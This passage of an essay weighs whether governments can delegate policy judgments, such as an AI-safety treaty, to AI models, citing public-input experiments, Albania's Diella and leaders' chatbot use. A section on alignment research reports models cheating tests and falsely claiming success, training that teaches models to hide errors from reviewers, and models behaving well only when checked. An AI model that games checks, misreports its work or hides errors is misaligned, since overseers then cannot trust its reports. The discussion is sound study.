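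The measure is still rough. The tests used AI models in place of human readers, and the models' scores correlated at only 0.48 with human scores on the one set of policies that both judged. The test also compares the machine's statements only with one another, so all of them could have been vaguer than a treaty would have to be.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agreement can depend on whether a question forces a tradeoff. In the experiment, AI agents represented simulated citizens in 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. When the researchers asked them to divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead, they disagreed at once. The simulated citizens may have been easier to please than real ones,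 but it is still plausible that, for the treaty, asking people how much growth they would give up for a given gain in safety would reveal much more about the balance they want than asking them to approve a paragraph about it.

### Who gets more influence?

Anthis and colleagues also used the budget task to measure each citizen's influence, by how closely the final budget matched the one that citizen wanted. In 5,947 discussions, citizens had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. They also had more influence if their agents spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. Citizens whose agents ran on Mistral Large had less influence than the rest. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

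These results are a problem for anyone who thinks a tradeoff is right because a fair procedure produced it. On that view, a good result can't make up for counting a citizen's views less because of the model that represented them. The problem is less serious if a budget has a correct answer apart from the procedure, since a procedure that favors talkative agents might still come close to it.

People who tried the process nevertheless liked it. Anthis and colleagues tested three versions with 746 people, in which participants joined the discussion themselves, were interviewed by an agent that then spoke for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Using agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But "direct participation" meant talking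 with four AI agents, so the study doesn't show how representation by an agent compares with a discussion among people. Participants also changed their own policy views less when an agent spoke for them, which is a loss if the purpose is to find out what citizens think after hearing the other side.

### Public input into AI companies' principles

AI companies face value tradeoffs when they write the principles their models should follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it in training. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to see what the public would write instead. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes how they invited about a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, to propose principles. Participants also voted on one another's proposals. The researchers trained a model on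 the resulting principles and compared it with one trained on the company's principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

This is good evidence that a company can turn public input into a working model. But most people would welcome lower bias, so it is weak evidence about whether the public struck a better balance where values conflict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The participants were also all American, while people in many other countries use the models.

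OpenAI funded similar experiments through a program called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that the companies have clearly explored such methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. If the sponsor can ignore an experiment's result, the experiment is only consultation. Even if a fair procedure alone could make principles right, consultation can't do that for the company's principles, because the public's votes didn't decide them.

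Agreement on a principle also does not settle how a model will apply it. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues in which different AI models applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for national AI models, would have the public draft, test, criticize and revise the principles in repeated rounds. If the tests used concrete cases, participants could see, before approving the wording, how a model would trade safety against growth under it.

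## Is it defensible to delegate these judgments to AI?

Even a model trained on principles the public had approved would need a defined role in government. Delegating a question means letting another party's judgment settle it rather than just inform it. Most government uses of AI don't go that far, at least officially. A model could have any of four roles in a decision about the treaty.

| Role | What the model does | What people still do |
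|---|---|---|
| Supplying evidence | Lists past arms-control agreements that allowed inspections | Interpret the evidence and judge the treaty |
| Advising | Estimates a 40% chance of success and explains why | Compare this with other advice and judge the treaty |
| Recommending by default | Marks the treaty "do not pursue", which stands unless an official objects within a week | Object if they notice a problem |
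| Deciding | Closes the file or opens talks | Deal with the result |

Letting an AI decide is always delegation, and letting its recommendations take effect unless an official intervenes becomes delegation if officials rarely object. An official with an hour to review sixty recommendations has one minute for each, and will probably let nearly all of them stand. An AI that only supplies evidence can also settle a question, for example by choosing which ten of a hundred precedents a minister reads.

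### What governments use AI for now

In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI avatar called Diella as the cabinet minister overseeing public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services. According to the Tirana Times, Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reported a more modest claim from the avatar's first speech, that it was "not here to replace people".

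Diella does not seem to have decided any tenders. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had yet to explain fully how Diella would oversee tenders. In September, the economy minister said the aim was to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government press notice. In November, Rama said work on the new procurement system was ready to begin. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* describes a system in which Diella helps with every step, including writing technical specifications and evaluating bids, while people make the decisions.

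Rama also argued that Diella would be immune to bribes. The software may be, but it depends on people who can be bribed. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, though they have not indicted anyone and the suspect contracts do not include Diella's development.

Elsewhere, leaders consult ordinary chatbots. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) describes how South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a dispute about whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. An opposition politician, Na Kyung-won, then asked Gemini too and got a warning that Lee's legal justification could threaten the agencies' neutrality. Na accused Lee of wording his question to get a favorable answer. Lee's office replied that he had used Gemini to verify legal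 facts, not to make government decisions. In the table's terms, the office was claiming that Gemini had supplied evidence, but Lee had also used the answer as an authority in a political argument.

In the United States, the role of AI is harder to establish. An October letter to President Trump from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cites reports that he spent hours with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, at a meeting in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would probably celebrate, and US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump's question called for a causal forecast, and even a good forecasting record does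 little to support forecasts of that kind. The letter argues that the law requires the White House to preserve such exchanges. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Grok's answer changed the decision or only matched it.

The same letter describes a case in which AI only supplied evidence but still nearly caused a crisis. The US military was preparing to intercept a Chinese ship that, according to an intelligence report, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They could correct this mistake because a ship's cargo is a matter of fact, but a mistaken claim that Beijing would never accept inspectors would have been much harder to catch.

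The Irish government lets civil servants use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the press, according to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*.

Policy researchers are interested in using AI to summarize reports and find gaps in the evidence. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues tested how well models understand such documents in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), a study for RAND. The models sorted claims the researchers had written about published reports into six categories of truthfulness, which separate problems such as unsupported assertions and partial inaccuracies. They were right 48% to 54% of the time. Random guessing would get about 17%, and some errors may have been between neighboring categories, so the models were more reliable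 than an accuracy near 50% might suggest. But anyone can check the answers to this task against the reports, and it would be odd to trust a system with a judgment about an untried treaty if it often misread the studies behind that judgment. The tested systems were basic versions, and newer or better-equipped ones may do better.

### The case for delegating

Nobody can verify human advisers' judgments about untried treaties either. Ministers act on the views of diplomats whose predictions nobody has ever scored, and the specialists Tetlock studied were barely more accurate than chance. A government that refused all advice it couldn't verify would have to reject most of what its foreign ministry offers. A fairer standard is whether AI gives better advice than whoever would otherwise give it.

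AI is also much easier to test than a diplomat. An official can ask a model the treaty question in a thousand different wordings overnight. An ambassador would not agree to that, and would remember their earlier answers anyway. The best AI systems forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on questions whose outcomes become known.

Refusing to use AI can also do harm. A small country's foreign ministry may employ nobody who has ever negotiated an inspection agreement, so its alternative may be a briefing from a larger country with its own interests. Suppose an AI model would misjudge 20 of every 100 proposals and the available human adviser would misjudge 30. Choosing the human would then lead to ten more mistakes. But we don't know the real figures for untried treaties, so this argument assumes that the skill AI has shown on other questions carries over to them.

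Businesses have begun to face the same choice. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 journal issue on AI in business strategy, predicts that companies will first hand over the decisions whose results they can measure best, even if other decisions require less sophisticated reasoning. In stock trading, once firms could see that algorithms performed better, competition quickly pushed them to hand over decisions. Judgments of political feasibility would come late in this process, because no one can measure how good they are. But a minister can consult a chatbot without waiting for proof that it performs well, and it will give a fluent answer about the treaty as quickly as one about interest rates.

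The essay also describes an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people who worked on strategic problems with a language model's help considered more aspects of each problem but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve. Harford points out that people who delegate forecasts also miss what they would learn from making them. Tetlock and two co-authors found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. A ministry that gets its 40% from a model may save a month of analysts' time, but those analysts will be less prepared when Beijing makes an unexpected offer.

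### Errors that survive review

The most detailed argument against relying on AI for such judgments comes from another field, alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably act as people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that plans to have AI systems do this research could produce convincing but badly wrong results, even if the systems are not trying to sabotage it.

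The argument starts from the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and competent people may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define what a bus looks like, but anyone can tell whether a photograph shows one. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed that light traveled through an invisible "aether", so they would have approved of research that assumed it.

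Developers often train AI models on human approval. On a task that people judge badly, this teaches a model to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice, which can lead to more flawed work passing review. Suppose a model writes 100 reports for a minister, of which 20 contain an obvious error and another 10 a subtle one. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, they miss 11 flawed reports. If training removes all the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones alone, reviewers will miss only 9. But training might remove only half of the obvious errors and turn the other half into subtle ones, because the model learns to present weak arguments more smoothly. The model would then write 20 flawed reports instead of 30, but 18 would reach the minister instead of 11.

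AI errors may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test", so the model under examination would know it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. In political advice, reviewers may treat accurate detail as a sign of competence. A diplomat who describes fifty treaties correctly is unlikely to make up the fifty-first, but we can't assume the same of a model.

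Sound papers can mislead a reader who wrongly treats them as independent. Suppose a model writes ten papers that find the treaty infeasible, and each was twice as likely to reach that finding if the treaty is infeasible as if it is feasible. An official who starts with even odds and treats the papers as independent will multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ and conclude that the treaty is infeasible by 1,024 to 1. But if all ten assume that Beijing will never admit inspectors, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would put the odds close to 2 to 1. AI-written papers are more likely to share an assumption because of the model's shared training, and a large volume of papers makes that assumption harder to find.

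In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research cannot count on this, because a false assurance of safety could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They also worry that research on very advanced AI may come to rely on arguments that no human can follow.

Some evidence supports the general concern. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, and reviewers can catch such cheating fairly easily. The argument by Bowkis and colleagues depends on reviewers missing a larger share of AI errors than of human ones, but they do not measure whether this happens.

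### Evaluating the adviser instead of the advice

When people can't judge an answer directly, they can sometimes judge the process that produced it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluation focused on the output from evaluation focused on the process behind it. A physicist can check a textbook on string theory by reading it, while everyone else has to consider the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other experts reviewed it. Similarly, people can study how an AI model behaves on tasks they can check, and examine its internal workings for signs that it is trying to mislead.

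Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In some work, people check whether a number improves. In ordinary science, experiments and mathematics constrain people's judgments. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debate, people can only think and argue. People have a weak record of settling such questions, so their approval is poor evidence that an AI model has answered one well.

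Carlsmith is still hopeful that checkable work can help with the rest. AI could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of evaluation, such as planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing which methods help people find them. Researchers could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones they can still check. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. For political judgment, they might train a model on coalition talks, which end within months, then test it on trade negotiations that concluded after its training data ended. Success on both would give them reason to take its view of the AI treaty more seriously. Carlsmith also suggests testing policy debates in simulated civilizations, and ForecastBench's experiments with Freeciv are a small step toward this.

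Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. They point out that nobody can measure how well skill carries over to a task without some way of evaluating that task. Breaking a hard question into easier ones may not be enough either, because some of the parts will still require judgment and their uncertainties will be linked. For example, a single AI accident could make several of the steps towards a treaty more likely.

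The two positions are compatible. Carlsmith expects the method to produce evidence about a model, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that such evidence is not yet strong enough to rely on when a mistake would be catastrophic. An official who only wants advice about the treaty can accept weaker evidence than one who plans to let the model decide. Neither kind of test would work on a model that deliberately behaved well whenever people could check it.

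### Does the argument hold for political judgment?

Judging whether a treaty is feasible is a fuzzy task, and people seem to do it badly. Politicians who misjudge what the public wants will probably approve of advice that contains the same mistake. A model trained on their approval would learn to repeat the mistake.

Human advisers also learn to please their superiors. A civil servant who writes what the minister wants to hear may win promotion, and the minister may never discover the errors the civil servant has learned to hide. So the difference from AI is partly one of degree. Training can use far more examples than a civil servant meets in a career, and one model can then advise a hundred ministries at once, whereas civil servants who flatter their superiors are trying to please different people.

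The worry about arguments that humans can't follow seems less serious in politics. A government has to persuade its parliament and the other side's negotiators, so an incomprehensible argument for the treaty would be of little use. An incomprehensible argument against seeking a treaty would be more dangerous, because a government can act on it by doing nothing.

Mistakes about a treaty's feasibility are also less likely to be irreversible than a false assurance that an AI system is safe. If talks fail, the government loses time and some political capital, but it can try again. Mistaken pessimism, however, stays hidden, whether it comes from a model or a human expert. Suppose a model screens 100 proposals, of which 10 would succeed if governments tried them, and it correctly judges 90% of those and 90% of the rest. It would approve 9 good proposals and 9 bad ones, and reject 1 good proposal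 and 81 bad ones. If governments tried all 18 approved proposals, they would see nine failures but never learn that one of the rejected proposals would have succeeded. They would conclude from the mistakes they could see that the model was too optimistic, and ask the developer to make it more cautious.

The argument applies differently to the value of the treaty. Bowkis and colleagues assume that there is a truth about whether a system is safe, which reviewers can miss. If there is also a moral truth about whether the treaty's benefits justify its downsides, the same argument applies, and training on approval could hide moral errors. If the right tradeoff instead depends on what citizens would accept after reflection, their considered approval is close to being the standard for a correct judgment. But companies usually train models on quick reactions from users and paid raters, not on the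 considered approval of those citizens.

### Reasons and someone to answer for them

Some philosophers would object to letting a model decide even if it made no mistakes. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argued that legitimate public decisions require not only good results but also a process that people can take part in and understand. His concern applies even to a system that outperforms people, since its advantage may come from methods they can't follow. The argument resembles Estlund's case against rule by experts.

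Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the people a decision harms. Citizens need these explanations to judge whether officials are using their power properly and had the authority to use it. An engineer who loses a job because of the treaty could ask why, and so could any other voter. If officials could answer only that they followed the model's judgment, the public would not learn what outweighed the lost growth or who had the right to make that choice.

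Citizens also need someone they can remove from office. Legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Diella could not be a minister under Albania's constitution because a minister is accountable to citizens and an algorithm cannot be.

Defenders of delegation can reply that human governments are opaque too. Cabinets meet in private, and politicians often give reasons that differ from their motives. Citizens still accept a court's judgment if the published reasons support it, without knowing what first led the judge to it. By this standard, a model's explanation would not have to report the true cause of its answer, as long as the reasons were good and a minister was prepared to defend them. This reply works well for advice, but it is weaker if the minister can't assess the reasons, because models can also produce persuasive arguments for false conclusions.

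Another reply is that elected governments already delegate decisions to bodies that voters can't remove, as many do when they let a central bank set interest rates. But the law usually gives the bank a goal, such as low inflation, and its governor has to explain publicly any failure to meet it. To give an AI system a similar mandate, parliament would first have to say how much growth it would give up for a given gain in safety, and it would then be making the value judgment it meant to delegate.

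In Albania, the decree that appointed Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for the AI system Diella. Voters therefore know whom to blame for its decisions, but this doesn't give them the reasons for those decisions. As of DW's report in 2025, the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, so Rama would have been answering for decisions that nobody outside the government could examine.

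Insisting on human decisions could also do serious harm. If a model were much better than ministers at avoiding catastrophes, the people who died because of the ministers' mistakes would have a complaint as serious as that of citizens who received no explanation. The objection from legitimacy therefore can't rule out every possible delegation. For now, though, nobody can show that any model has such an advantage on questions like the treaty, so governments have little to justify the loss of accountability.

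### Conditions for delegating

*Can AI Do Strategy?* suggests that companies will delegate a decision once they can score results repeatedly, limit the damage from errors, define a good result and hold someone responsible. A government can't repeatedly score the results of the treaty decision, so it would need other safeguards. The table applies five common proposals to the two parts of the treaty question.

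| Condition | Can the treaty be achieved? | Is it worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is reversible | Yes for opening talks. A refusal is also reversible, but produces no evidence that it was wrong | Only partly. Nobody can recover lost years of growth or undo a catastrophe |
| The weights are public | Officials publish the probability of each step and the past cases behind it | Elected representatives set the exchange rate between safety and growth |
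| Several independent models agree | Removes some errors, but not those that the models share | Shows which answers are common, but gives none of them authority |
| A named person is responsible | An official signs the estimate | A minister defends the tradeoff in parliament |
| People can contest the result | Outside experts can rerun the analysis | Citizens can challenge the weights and demand a vote |

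Being able to reverse a decision helps only if someone reviews it. A government could ask a separate team to re-examine a random tenth of the proposals that a model had rejected, and it could refuse to drop any major option solely because a model judged it infeasible. Both rules would take up some analysts' time, but they are aimed at mistakes that events won't expose.

*Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026) recommends trying several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as a researcher would ask colleagues from different fields. This seems especially useful for the treaty, because American and Chinese models may make different assumptions about what Beijing would accept. If the models agreed, that would still be weaker evidence than it looked, because models from different companies share many errors. Disagreement would be more informative, because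 it would show officials which assumption to investigate.

Naming a responsible person does little good if that person has one minute to review each recommendation, since they would take the blame without any control. Bryson argues that a leader needs to belong to a network that holds power to account, and that the normal rules for sensitive decisions still apply when AI is involved. A minister should therefore have the time and staff to review the advice and a real opportunity to reject it. The government should also keep the exact questions put to the AI and its answers, as the House Democrats demand. Na could challenge Lee's use of Gemini because Lee had published the response.

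The right to contest works less well for treaties than for individual decisions. A company that loses a tender knows it lost and can appeal, but when a ministry quietly drops a treaty, nobody in particular loses, and the people who might have benefited may never hear of it. The ministry would have to publish a list of the options it dropped, with its reasons, so that opposition parties and researchers could object.

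Under these conditions, AI could do much of the work on feasibility. Models could collect precedents, estimate the chance of each step and search for the assumption that matters most. They could even make recommendations by default on small, reversible matters, such as which draft clauses an engineer should review. On the treaty's value, they could work out what would be lost under each policy, point out considerations that officials had missed and show where a minister's weights contradicted earlier decisions. People would choose the weights, because whoever makes that choice must have the authority to do so.

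A government brings the two parts together when it compares the estimated chance of success with the lowest chance the public would accept. In the earlier example, citizens thought an attempt worthwhile if it had at least a 20% chance of success. If estimates from several models ranged from 30% to 50%, a minister could open talks without deciding which model to believe, although all the estimates might still be wrong in the same direction. If they ranged from 10% to 30%, the decision would depend on which model the minister trusted, and the minister should have to explain that choice to parliament.
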